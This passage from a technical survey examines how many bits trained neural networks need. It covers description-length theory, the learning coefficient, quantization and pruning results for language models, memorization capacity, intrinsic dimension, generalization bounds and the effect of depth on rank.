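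The sender then finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the nearest entry on the list, and codes the data with that entry. The right tolerance ε is about 1/n. With n examples, the best fit is about 1/n away from the truth, so a finer list lengthens the first part of the message, which identifies the entry, without shortening the coded data by much. A list that is coarser by a factor g lengthens the coded data by up to about g and shortens the first part by only about λ·log g. At ε = 1/n, the extra length of the coded data stays bounded, and −log V(1/n) gives the other two terms by the volume law. The Bayesian free energy has the same leading terms for the same reason.

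With n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is 19.93. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500, so its leading term is about 9,970 bits. If a model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 100 instead, the leading term is about 1,990 bits. Storing either model at 16 bits per weight takes 16,000 bits. If m is 2 instead of 1, the second term saves about 4 bits.

The bounded term doesn't grow with n, but it can be large. In the regular model, multiplying every curvature by 100 adds 3.3 bits per parameter, or about 3,300 bits in total. The theorem doesn't guarantee that λ·log n is the largest part of the message for a network with a billion parameters and a realistic amount of data.

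Some of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic for large networks. The model must be able to represent the true distribution exactly. If the model's best distribution is 0.01 bits per example worse than the true one, a million examples add 10,000 bits, five times the leading term for λ = 100. The examples must be independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for language. They avoid the problem by treating each full window of training text as one example, but this doesn't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The loss must also be analytic, which generally excludes ReLU networks.

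The theorem shows that a code exists, but it doesn't provide a practical compressor, because the sender and receiver would have to know the volume around every entry on the list. The available estimates of λ don't solve this problem. Urdshals and colleagues, who also compressed the Pythia language models directly, estimated λ in the hundreds for these models, but they list these values as unrealistic. With λ = 500 and 100 million windows of text, the leading term for an entire language model would be about 13,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes.

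A prequential code can reach the same leading term. The expected excess loss of a Bayesian average after i examples is about λ/i (section three), and summing this from i = 1 to n gives about λ·log n. Networks trained by gradient descent need not follow that curve. If their excess loss falls more slowly, for example like 1/√i, the sum grows like √n, and no fixed λ describes the message length.

### What a code length measures

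Two papers from 2026 subtract different quantities from the prequential length. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract n times the final network's test loss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract its total loss on the training labels and call the result the prequential regret. It follows that

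regret = excess description length + n·(test loss − training loss).

Suppose the prequential code uses an average of 1.2 bits per label to encode 50,000 labels, and the final network has a training loss of 0.1 bits per label and a test loss of 0.6. The regret is 55,000 bits. Of these, 30,000 are excess description length, which reflects improvement on new data, and 25,000 come from the gap between test and training loss.

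The two measures differ most clearly on random labels. No code can compress these labels, so with ten classes the prequential length is at least about 3.32 bits per label. A network that memorizes them has a training loss near zero, so its regret is at least about 3.32n bits, and its weights do contain the labels. Donoway and colleagues argue that the excess description length is zero, because nothing the network learned helps with new labels. This holds only if the test loss stays at 3.32 bits per label. A network that gives one arbitrary class a probability of 0.91 and every other class 0.01 has a test loss of 5.99 bits, which can make the excess description length negative. An excess description length near or below zero therefore means that the network learned nothing useful for new data, though it may still have stored a lot of information.

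Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. For deterministic training, this length is the entropy of the weights given the training inputs. The proof requires the trained network to assign the training labels at least as much probability as those labels have when the inputs and final weights are known. Yang and colleagues expect this condition to fail for networks that fit poorly or memorize strongly, and they cannot check it directly.

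The description length in this theorem is also a narrow one, the entropy of the weights given the inputs. With deterministic training, the inputs and labels together fix the weights, so this entropy cannot exceed the entropy of the labels given the inputs. The theorem effectively assumes that the receiver already knows the labelling rule, so if the photographs leave almost no doubt about their labels, both entropies are close to zero, however complicated the network is.

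Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. On CIFAR-100, the correlations were also above 0.9 across 99 networks. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the gap is one of the two terms in the regret per example. The correlation with the gap in classification error, also 0.92 on CIFAR-10, is similar but less direct evidence.

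Their bound on test error does not strengthen the case. For deterministic training, it excludes any number of test errors whose probability under a random split of the examples into training and test sets is below a threshold. But the code also uses bits to specify the split, which lowers the threshold below one over the number of possible splits. Every split has exactly that probability, so the bound cannot exclude any possible outcome, even one in which every test answer is wrong.

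Short prequential codes go with good generalization because the network codes each label before training on it. The code is therefore short only if the network predicts unseen labels well throughout training.

This also means that a prequential length depends on the training run, not just the final weights. Donoway and colleagues point out that a different learning rate can change it. The starting weights matter too: if a pretrained model needs only a few examples to perform a task, the excess description length is small because the model already had most of the ability. Donoway and colleagues also report that fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of weights fall behind full fine-tuning once the task requires more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for an existing ability, or more than about 1 bit for a new one. Both limits are far below the 16 bits used to store each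 weight.

Code lengths also give little weight to rare inputs. A rule that saves one bit on one input in a thousand lowers the average loss by only 0.001 bits, so an elaborate mechanism for unusual cases can barely affect the excess description length. Donoway and colleagues stress that their measure is not semantic, meaning that it records how much predictions improved but not the mechanism behind the improvement.

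Finally, the shortest description depends on how much computation the receiver can do. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules of the games, the training program and the random seed would fit in a short message, and a receiver with enough computing power could regenerate all the weights from it. Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the running time. Their measure, epiplexity, is the length of the model in the best two-part code whose model runs within a fixed time. Repeating the training may exceed that limit, so a network that a very short program could regenerate can still need a long description.

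## How far can trained networks be compressed in practice?

Quantization, pruning and low-rank factorization are the usual ways to shrink a trained network. A network's compressibility is how much one of these methods can shrink it before the loss rises by a stated tolerance.

Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few values. A two-bit weight can take four values, for example a small and a large magnitude with either sign. Each row or group of weights shares a scale, a more precise number by which these values are multiplied to fit the weights. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) uses groups of 32, so if each scale takes 16 bits, its "two-bit" weights take 2.5 bits each on average.

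Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes whole neurons or attention heads. Researchers also prune to isolate circuits, but here the aim is only to save space. The compressed file must record which weights were kept. If half are kept, in no particular pattern, recording their positions takes one bit per original weight, so a network with 16-bit weights shrinks to an average of nine bits per original weight instead of eight.

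Factorization compresses a weight matrix by removing its weakest components. Any p × q matrix is a sum of simple components, each with a strength called a singular value. Storing only the n strongest takes n(p + q + 1) numbers instead of pq. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, keeping 512 components takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million, but keeping 2,048 or more saves nothing.

Each method produces a shorter description of the network that still works. The network therefore needs at most the bits in that description, plus a short program to rebuild the weights, and it may need far fewer. For example, in the regression with coefficients 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000, no coefficient can be removed, but one short rule generates them all.

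Different compression methods can also give different estimates of how compressible the same network is. *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) studied an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and recalls them. The network recalled perfectly with two-bit weights, but removing 10 percent of the weights significantly reduced its accuracy. If we tested only pruning, almost the whole network would seem necessary.

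### Bits per weight in language models

Engineers can quantize a network by rounding its weights after training, or by rounding them throughout training so that the network adapts. Rounding after training takes less compute. GPTQ, a common method for it, chooses the rounded weights to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals on sample text.

Trained networks can usually be quantized to four bits per weight with little loss of accuracy. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about patient records. At four bits, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 95.3 to 92.1 percent, and that of Qwen3-30B from 95.1 to 94.1 percent. At eight bits, however, Llama's accuracy was only 65.1 percent. Since four bits per weight are almost enough for this model, eight must be too, so the eight-bit failure must come from the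 quantization method.

Compressing weights to two bits each is harder. *LC-QAT* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding each weight separately degrades models severely at this precision. It gets better results by rounding several weights together to the nearest vector in a set. *FidelityQ* (2026) still rounds each weight separately but uses selected text to adjust the allowed values, and improves on comparable methods for LLaMA and Qwen models.

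In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) measured a compressed model's capacity by the size of the uncompressed model that reaches the same loss. They trained Llama-style models with compressed weights from the start. A model with N one-bit weights did as well as one with 0.466N ordinary 16-bit weights, so it takes about 2.1 one-bit weights to replace one ordinary weight. The last column below extends this calculation to the other settings, including the bits for the positions of surviving weights but not those for scales.

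| Compression | Worth of one weight, in 16-bit weights | Bits to replace one 16-bit weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.923 | 4.3 |
| 2-bit weights | 0.702 | 2.8 |
| 1-bit weights | 0.466 | 2.1 |
| Half the weights zero | 0.871 | 10.3 |
| Three quarters zero | 0.622 | 7.7 |

Quantization comes out far ahead of pruning, although pruned networks would need fewer bits if their surviving weights were also quantized.

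Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had proposed a formula for the same quantity. With P bits per weight, they put the effective parameter count at

N·(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where γ is a constant fitted to experiments. If we choose γ = 1.56 to match Frantar and colleagues' four-bit value, the formula gives 0.72 for two bits and 0.47 for one, close to the measured 0.702 and 0.466. The two groups disagree more about rounding the activations as well, but activations are not part of a description of the weights.

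These figures apply to networks trained with rounded weights throughout. They put an upper limit on the number of bits needed to reach a given loss, but a particular network trained at 16 bits may tolerate less rounding.

*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that 1.58 bits per weight is the limiting precision. This is log₂ 3, the number of bits needed for a weight that can be −1, 0 or 1. The argument is about which functions a quantized architecture can express, so it does not set a minimum for the information in one trained network, which might still have a short description in which many weights follow the same rule.

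### Longer training

Kumar and colleagues also quantized networks after training. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, as part of a set of 465 runs, and fitted the rise in loss with

δ = C·(D^a/N^b)·e^(−P/γ),

where D is the number of training tokens and the constants differ from those above. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Past some point, further training makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that more data packs more information into the weights, so rounding them does more harm.

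Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute this explanation. They followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the four-bit quantization error rose early and then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. It jumped when the learning rate fell at the end of training.

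They then trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, between 12 and 100 billion tokens, and the final errors were similar. They also reproduced Kumar and colleagues' result with the original learning-rate schedule. When they instead kept the learning rate constant until a final decay, the damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million.

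A short decay phase adds little data, yet it changed the error more than trillions of earlier tokens did, which is strong evidence that the amount of data is not the main cause. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which requires no further training, gave a lower loss at three bits than any run that ended with a decay.

Curvature is a better explanation. If the allowed values are a distance h apart, rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −h/2 and h/2 and have variance h²/12. Near a minimum, if the errors are independent, they raise the loss by about

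h²·trace(H)/24.

Removing one bit doubles h and quadruples the damage, which is consistent with the exponential in Kumar and colleagues' formula. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as it decayed, much like the quantization error.

The trace is still a poor measure of information, because rescaling the weights can increase both the trace and the damage from rounding without changing the function, as in the two-weight network.

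### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) predicts compressibility in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used checkpoints from training step 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable.

To quantize a checkpoint, they clipped every weight to a range [−m, m] and rounded it to one of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values in that range, including zero. They chose m to minimize the loss. The critical n_q is the smallest one that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since an increase of 0.5 divides the typical probability of the correct next token by 1.65 if the loss is in nats per token, as is usual. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend there, and other tolerances gave similar patterns.

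The local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates used the RMSProp variant of SGLD, with τ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains of 100 or 200 steps. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end processor.

Within each model, the critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC, and linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98. But the fits cover only part of each curve because the researchers excluded some checkpoints. Two more checkpoints are missing because the quantization method failed at step 90,000 for the models with 14 and 70 million parameters.

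Other ways of disturbing or compressing the weights gave weaker results.

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantization with m set to the largest weight | n_q still rises, with worse linear fits |
| Factorizing selected layers | the fraction of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | the tolerated noise mostly falls, as expected |
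| Noise of equal size on all weights | no simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | curves too irregular to compare |

The factorization measure can vary only a little for the smallest models, because the method does not factorize the embedding matrices, which hold most of these models' parameters.

### Do the experiments confirm the theory?

Urdshals and colleagues connect rounding to the LLC through volume. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d parameters into cells of volume h^d. Setting this equal to the low-loss volume ε^λ, and ignoring constants and the multiplicity, gives

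log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

So the logarithm of n_q should be linear in λ. But they plot n_q itself, and say the formula predicts its linear rise. A straight line and an exponential are hard to tell apart over a short range, so the good fits don't show which relation is right. If n_q tripled along an exact exponential, a straight line fitted at evenly spaced values of λ would still have an R² of 0.98.

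A bigger problem is that the formula predicts too small an effect. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, raising λ from 400 to 500 would increase n_q by one part in 100 million. Even raising λ from zero to its maximum possible value, d/2, would multiply n_q by only 1.41. The terms the formula omits must account for nearly all the bits a weight needs, and probably for the trend as well.

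The volume condition is also too weak. Urdshals and colleagues call it a surrogate for the condition they need, that the whole cell lies inside the low-loss region. Suppose the loss is u², v can vary between −1 and 1 without affecting it, and the tolerance ε is 0.0001. The low-loss region is then a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with area 0.04. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.2, so rounding can move u by 0.1 and raise the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A square cell that fits can have sides of at most 0.02, just as if v were not free, so rounding every weight on the same grid cannot use the free direction to save bits.

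Both the estimated LLC and the critical n_q generally rise during training, so any other quantity that rose steadily would also correlate with n_q. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting n_q against the training step instead of the LLC gives similar curves. A better test would compare networks that have the same loss after the same number of steps but different LLCs.

Curvature could link the two measurements. With τ = 30 and γ = 300, the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate gives about 0.05μ for a direction of curvature μ, provided μ is well below 10. The estimate would then be roughly proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which also controls the damage from rounding. But curvature can't be the full explanation, because the tolerance for equal-sized noise would then have fallen steadily as the LLC rose, and it did not.

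The size of the weights may explain the difference. The theory concerns the spacing h, but n_q is roughly 2m/h, so n_q rises if the weights grow while the tolerated spacing stays the same. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changing weight sizes affected the equal-noise results. The equal-noise experiment is closer to the theory than the quantization plots are, but it supports the theory least. The Pythia results show that later checkpoints tend to have higher LLC estimates and need finer rounding, but they do not establish why.

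### How many bits can a network store?

Compressing a trained network gives an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe it. Researchers find a lower bound by training networks on random data. Random data have no shorter description, so if using a network shortens their code by a million bits, its weights must take at least a million bits to describe.

Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Together these carry about 47 bits, not counting the name. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 100 million parameters can store the biographies of nearly four million people. With 100 exposures, models stored 1 bit per parameter, and mixing in seven times as much useless text cut the storage of useful facts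 by a factor of 20.

They also quantized these models after training. Rounding the weights to eight bits lost no knowledge, but rounding them to four bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. So when a network stores as many random facts as it can, each weight needs between 2 and 8 bits. Four-bit rounding does more damage here than in the clinical test, perhaps because ordinary language models store less relative to their capacity, or because the clinical questions depend on less of what the model stores.

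In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random data sets of increasing size until the number of stored bits stopped rising. Each data set consisted of sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried 704 bits. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the number of bits per weight increased the amount stored by only 9 percent. Morris and colleagues treat these values as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

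At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold 29 billion bits. Such models train on as many as 15 trillion tokens. At about three bits per token, that text contains about 1,500 times as much information as the model can hold, so the model can memorize only a tiny part of it. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, the test loss peaked when the data set contained about as much information as the model could hold, and fell as the data set grew further.

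The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels. It also found that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes as the general finding of recent work.

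Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the proportionality. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, with extensive tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact. As the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically. They attribute the earlier linear results to limited tuning and too little training.

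The conflict is smaller than it looks because the parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of weights for each entity and relation. In the experiments, this table grows with the number of facts. The remaining parameters grow only as the square of a logarithm, so at fixed precision they cannot store all the random facts, and the table must hold most of the information. The result shows that relatively few parameters are needed to read facts out of a large table, but it doesn't show that a parameter can store an unlimited number of bits.

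Basareh and colleagues also cite a theorem that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. A million random yes-or-no facts contain a million bits, so storing them in a thousand parameters would require a thousand bits per parameter.

### Intrinsic dimension

Much smaller numbers come from fine-tuning, in which an existing model trains further on a new task. Instead of adjusting all d weights, we can write

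w = w₀ + Pz,

where w₀ is the pretrained model, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of k numbers. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k that reaches a chosen share of the performance of full fine-tuning, usually 90 percent.

Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 335 million parameters. They found that 207 numbers were enough for MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions. The researchers expect the true values to be lower, because a random subspace is a crude way to look for a solution.

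If the good solutions form a set of dimension s, a random k-dimensional subspace typically meets it once k + s reaches d. The smallest such k is therefore about d − s, the number of constraints the task imposes. Because the loss measures only this task, the set of good solutions can include models that have lost other abilities.

At 16 bits each, the 207 numbers take 414 bytes. But these bytes describe only the change from the pretrained model, so they are useless without its 335 million weights. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896 numbers for the same task. RoBERTa-Large probably needed fewer because it already had more of the required ability, not because it is a simpler model overall.

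Measurements of adapters also don't show how many bits the underlying model holds. A LoRA adapter leaves a model's weight matrices fixed and adds a trainable product of two narrow matrices to each. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits of random text per adapter parameter. This figure measures only the capacity of the change to the weights.

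If w₀ is random instead of pretrained, the receiver can rebuild it from a seed, so the method can describe the whole network. The subspace codes for MNIST and CIFAR-10 work this way.

### Guarantees from compressed models

A short description can also guarantee performance on new data. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data well by luck. If a network's description takes L nats and there are m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

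test loss − training loss ≤ Δ·√((L + log(1/δ))/(2m)),

where Δ is the range of the loss. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 in an error rate with a million examples, the network must fit into about 29,000 bits.

That is very demanding for a language model, because tokens in a document depend on one another. Only whole documents count as independent examples, and models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) gave the first guarantees for language models that were better than random guessing. Its method, SubLoRA, trains an adapter inside a random subspace, so that a short list of numbers determines all the weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that this took more than hundredfold compression, which severely degraded the models.

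Later work treats each token as a data point, as in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). With N parameters at b bits each and D training tokens, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues define the complexity

C ≈ (N/D)·b·log 2,

and bound the gap by

C·log V + √(2C) + Σ√C + (loss added by quantization).

V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The paper's example has 20 tokens per parameter, three bits per weight, a vocabulary of 50,000, and values of about 0.1 for both Σ and the quantization loss. The bound is about 1.8 nats per token. With a training loss of around 2, this guarantees a loss below 3.8, compared with 10.8 for random guessing.

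A bound of this kind can be tight because data is plentiful rather than because the effective number of parameters is small. With the same formula but all 16 bits and no quantization loss, the bound is about 7.1 nats, which is still slightly better than guessing. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio that some current models reach, it falls to 0.17 nats without any compression. Unlike the bound for documents, it applies only to new tokens in the contexts that appeared in training, not to new documents.

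Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues evaluated their bound on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each at a checkpoint trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The bound became tighter as the models grew, partly because larger models lost less from quantization. They also calculated an upper limit on the information in the unquantized weights by adding up what the model could have learned from the data during training. This limit grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the larger models needed fewer bits per parameter.

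## Do depth and nonlinearity stop the weights from being compressed?

Without nonlinear functions, a deep network can be compressed exactly. Two linear layers combine into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

A classifier for MNIST digits with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters. If the network is linear, a single 10 × 784 matrix and ten biases compute the same function, so 7,850 parameters are enough.

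A ReLU between the layers prevents this merger, because ReLU(W₁x + b₁) is not a linear function of x. Rescaling still makes one parameter per hidden neuron redundant, which leaves at most 79,410 free parameters. This is a reduction of about 0.1 percent, compared with 90 percent for the linear network.

These figures are for exact compression, which must preserve the output on every possible input. Approximate compression only has to keep the loss on the data within a tolerance, and nonlinearity hinders this much less.

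### Functional dimension

The functional dimension of a network is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter its function. For a given list of inputs, J is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. The functional dimension is the largest rank J can have for any finite list of inputs. For squared error at a perfect fit, the Hessian has the same rank as J on the training inputs, so its rank cannot exceed the functional dimension.

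*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) works through a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with a ReLU on the output as well. It has seven parameters, but its functional dimension is at most five. One setting that reaches five is

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(4 − x) + 1).

The graph consists of three straight lines: 5 − x up to x = 2.5, then x up to x = 4, then 2x − 4. Five numbers determine it: the positions of the two kinks, the slope each hidden neuron contributes, and the output bias. The middle slope is the sum of the outer two, so it is not a separate number. The two missing dimensions correspond to rescaling each of the two hidden neurons.

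Other settings have a lower functional dimension. If both output weights and the output bias are −1, the input to the final ReLU is always negative. The network then outputs zero everywhere, even after small parameter changes, so its functional dimension is zero.

Grigsby and colleagues measured how often randomly chosen parameters reach the maximum. At depth 4, the shares were 25, 48 and 66 percent for widths of 5, 10 and 15. At depth 6, they were 1, 3 and 5 percent for the same widths. Freedom beyond rescaling is therefore common in deep, narrow networks. The shares don't measure the size of that freedom, because a network one dimension below the maximum counts the same as one a hundred below.

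Restricting the inputs to a data distribution can make many more parameters redundant. If a hidden neuron's input is positive for every example, its ReLU has no effect and the neuron is linear on the data. Suppose 80 of the 100 neurons in the MNIST network are like this. Those 80 merge into one 10 × 784 matrix with ten biases, and the other 20 keep their 795 parameters each. The total is 7,850 + 15,900 = 23,750, or 23,730 after rescaling. The smaller network gives identical outputs on the data, but it can differ on an input that would switch off one of the 80 neurons. Neurons that switch between examples can't be merged this way. Merging saves parameters here as long as at least ten of the hundred neurons never switch.

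### Exact results for deep linear networks

Linear networks show what depth does without nonlinearity. Singh and colleagues derived their Hessian ranks for squared error. Let r be the number of independent inputs, K the number of outputs, and q the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. When every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, the Hessian rank at a perfect fit is

q(r + K − q).

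If K ≤ r and no hidden layer is narrower than the output, this number is Kr, the number of entries in the merged matrix. Adding or widening layers doesn't change it.

Before training, the errors are not zero and the other part of the Hessian adds to the rank. In experiments, Singh and colleagues found a total of

2qM − Lq² + q(r + K),

where M is the number of hidden neurons and L is the number of weight matrices. This grows with the sum of the hidden widths, whereas the parameter count grows with the products of neighbouring widths. The table applies both formulas to linear networks without biases, assuming that all 784 inputs are independent.

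| Layer widths | Parameters | Hessian rank at random weights | Hessian rank at a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–100–10 | 79,400 | 9,740 | 7,840 |
| 784–100–100–10 | 89,400 | 11,640 | 7,840 |
| 784–1,000–1,000–10 | 1,794,000 | 47,640 | 7,840 |

Only the last column counts constrained directions, because the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum.

The learning coefficient λ does depend on depth. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give Aoyagi's formula for any combination of widths. If all L matrices are h × h and their product has rank s, it simplifies to

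λ = s(2h − s)/2 + (L + 1)(h − s)²/(4L),

plus a remainder of at most L/16. Here are the values for h = 1,000 and s = 250.

| Weight matrices | Parameters | λ | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2,000,000 | 429,688 | 859,375 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 373,438 | 746,875 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 360,788 | 721,575 |

The effective number of parameters, 2λ, falls as the parameter count rises a hundredfold. Most of the fall comes from adding the first few layers, and 2λ never goes below about 719,000, excluding the remainder. If the product has full rank, 2λ is 1,000,000 at every depth. So depth lowers the effective number only when the target has low rank, and only by a limited amount.

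Furman and Lau also plotted λ for random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2,000, and found that λ falls with depth. Their plot exaggerates the effect of depth alone, because the deeper networks also had lower ranks. The rank of the product of the weight matrices cannot exceed the narrowest width, and among 800 randomly chosen widths the narrowest is almost always close to 100.

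### What survives nonlinearity

The exact reductions in parameter count found in linear networks mostly disappear in nonlinear ones. For ReLU networks with several hidden layers, Singh and colleagues found in experiments that the rank of JᵀJ has an upper bound equal to the number of parameters minus one per hidden neuron, and minus any directions that the inputs don't constrain. For a network with 64 independent inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, 10 outputs and no biases, the bound is 2,670 out of 2,720 parameters, compared with 640 from the linear formula.

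Nonlinearity affects the approximate savings less than the exact ones. In the small tanh and ReLU networks discussed earlier, the linear formula still predicted how many eigenvalues were clearly above zero. Part of this agreement may be because tanh is almost linear for small inputs. A network that relies more on its nonlinearity could deviate further from the formula, and Singh and colleagues have no proof for the nonlinear case.

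Trained weights are also only approximately low-rank. Singh and colleagues prove that, in a linear network with square matrices, an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent never changes the exact rank of a weight matrix in finite time. The proof assumes that the layers start out balanced in size and that the inputs in each class average to zero. Training can shrink a singular value toward zero, but the rank falls only if we treat singular values below a chosen threshold as zero.

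### Weight decay and the bottleneck rank

Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, pushes singular values to shrink, and depth changes which ones shrink. Suppose a linear network with L layers has to multiply its input by s along some direction. The total penalty is smallest when every layer multiplies by s^(1/L), which adds a penalty of s^(2/L) per layer.

| Layers | Cost per layer, s = 100 | Cost per layer, s = 1 | Cost per layer, s = 0.01 |
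|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.91 |

A weak direction adds almost nothing to the weight decay penalty in a shallow network, but in a very deep one every direction, weak or strong, adds about 1 per layer. The penalty then depends mainly on the number of directions, so weight decay favours a low-rank product of the weight matrices.

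*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot) extends this argument to fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations. The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest k for which the function can be computed in two piecewise linear steps, the first reducing the input to k numbers and the second computing the output from those numbers alone. As depth grows, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent the function, divided by the number of layers, approaches a limit between the highest rank of the function's derivative matrix and the function's bottleneck rank. Jacot conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank. The two bounds can differ. For example, a function that returns each point of a circle unchanged has a derivative of rank 1 along the circle, but its bottleneck rank is 2, because a circle does not fit into a line without overlapping.

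Jacot proves that keeping the sum of squared weights small forces most layers into a simple form. Suppose this sum is at most kL + c and the derivative matrix has rank k at some input. Then, for any fraction p, at least (1 − p)L of the L layers lie within a squared distance C/(pL) of a matrix that passes k numbers on unchanged, where C is c minus a term that depends on the derivative. A very deep network of this kind compresses its input in a few layers, copies k numbers through most of the others, and expands them again near the output.

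Depth can encourage compression, but it can also push it too far. In an experiment with a synthetic task of bottleneck rank 2, the shallower networks had middle layers of rank 3. In deeper networks the rank fell to 2, and the sum of squared weights was close to 2L + 34, where L is the number of layers. In still deeper networks the rank fell to 1, and beyond 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero. Jacot never saw a network fit the data with a rank below the true one.

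The theorem is too weak to explain networks of this size. With C = 34, which ignores the derivative term, a network would need 680 layers to guarantee that half of its layers lie within a squared distance of 0.1. The experiments are better evidence. Another network, with 25 layers of width 200, learned to predict the course of an optimization process that can be summarized by two numbers. Each of its middle weight matrices had two large singular values. A rank-2 factorization would store such a matrix in 802 numbers instead of 40,000, although errors from the discarded singular values could build up over many layers.

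A network with a low bottleneck rank can still be complex. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite data set with distinct inputs by placing the examples along a line and mapping each point on the line to its target. All the complexity is then in the first and last layers. For such solutions, Jacot's second-order term, which measures how irregular a function is, grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of examples, and this may be why training avoids them. The theory requires weight decay and weights with a nearly minimal norm, and it does not cover transformers, in which skip connections carry information past each layer.

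### Low rank in the features

Li and Xu look for low rank in a layer's features, which are its outputs on the data, instead of in its weights. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026), they prove that, for fully connected networks and up to constants and logarithms, the gap between test loss and training loss is at most

√[(1/n) Σₗ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁)·kₗ].

Here n is the number of examples, dₗ is the width of layer l, and kₗ is the effective rank of its input features. The effective rank is a smoothed count of directions, based on a similar idea to MacKay's count.

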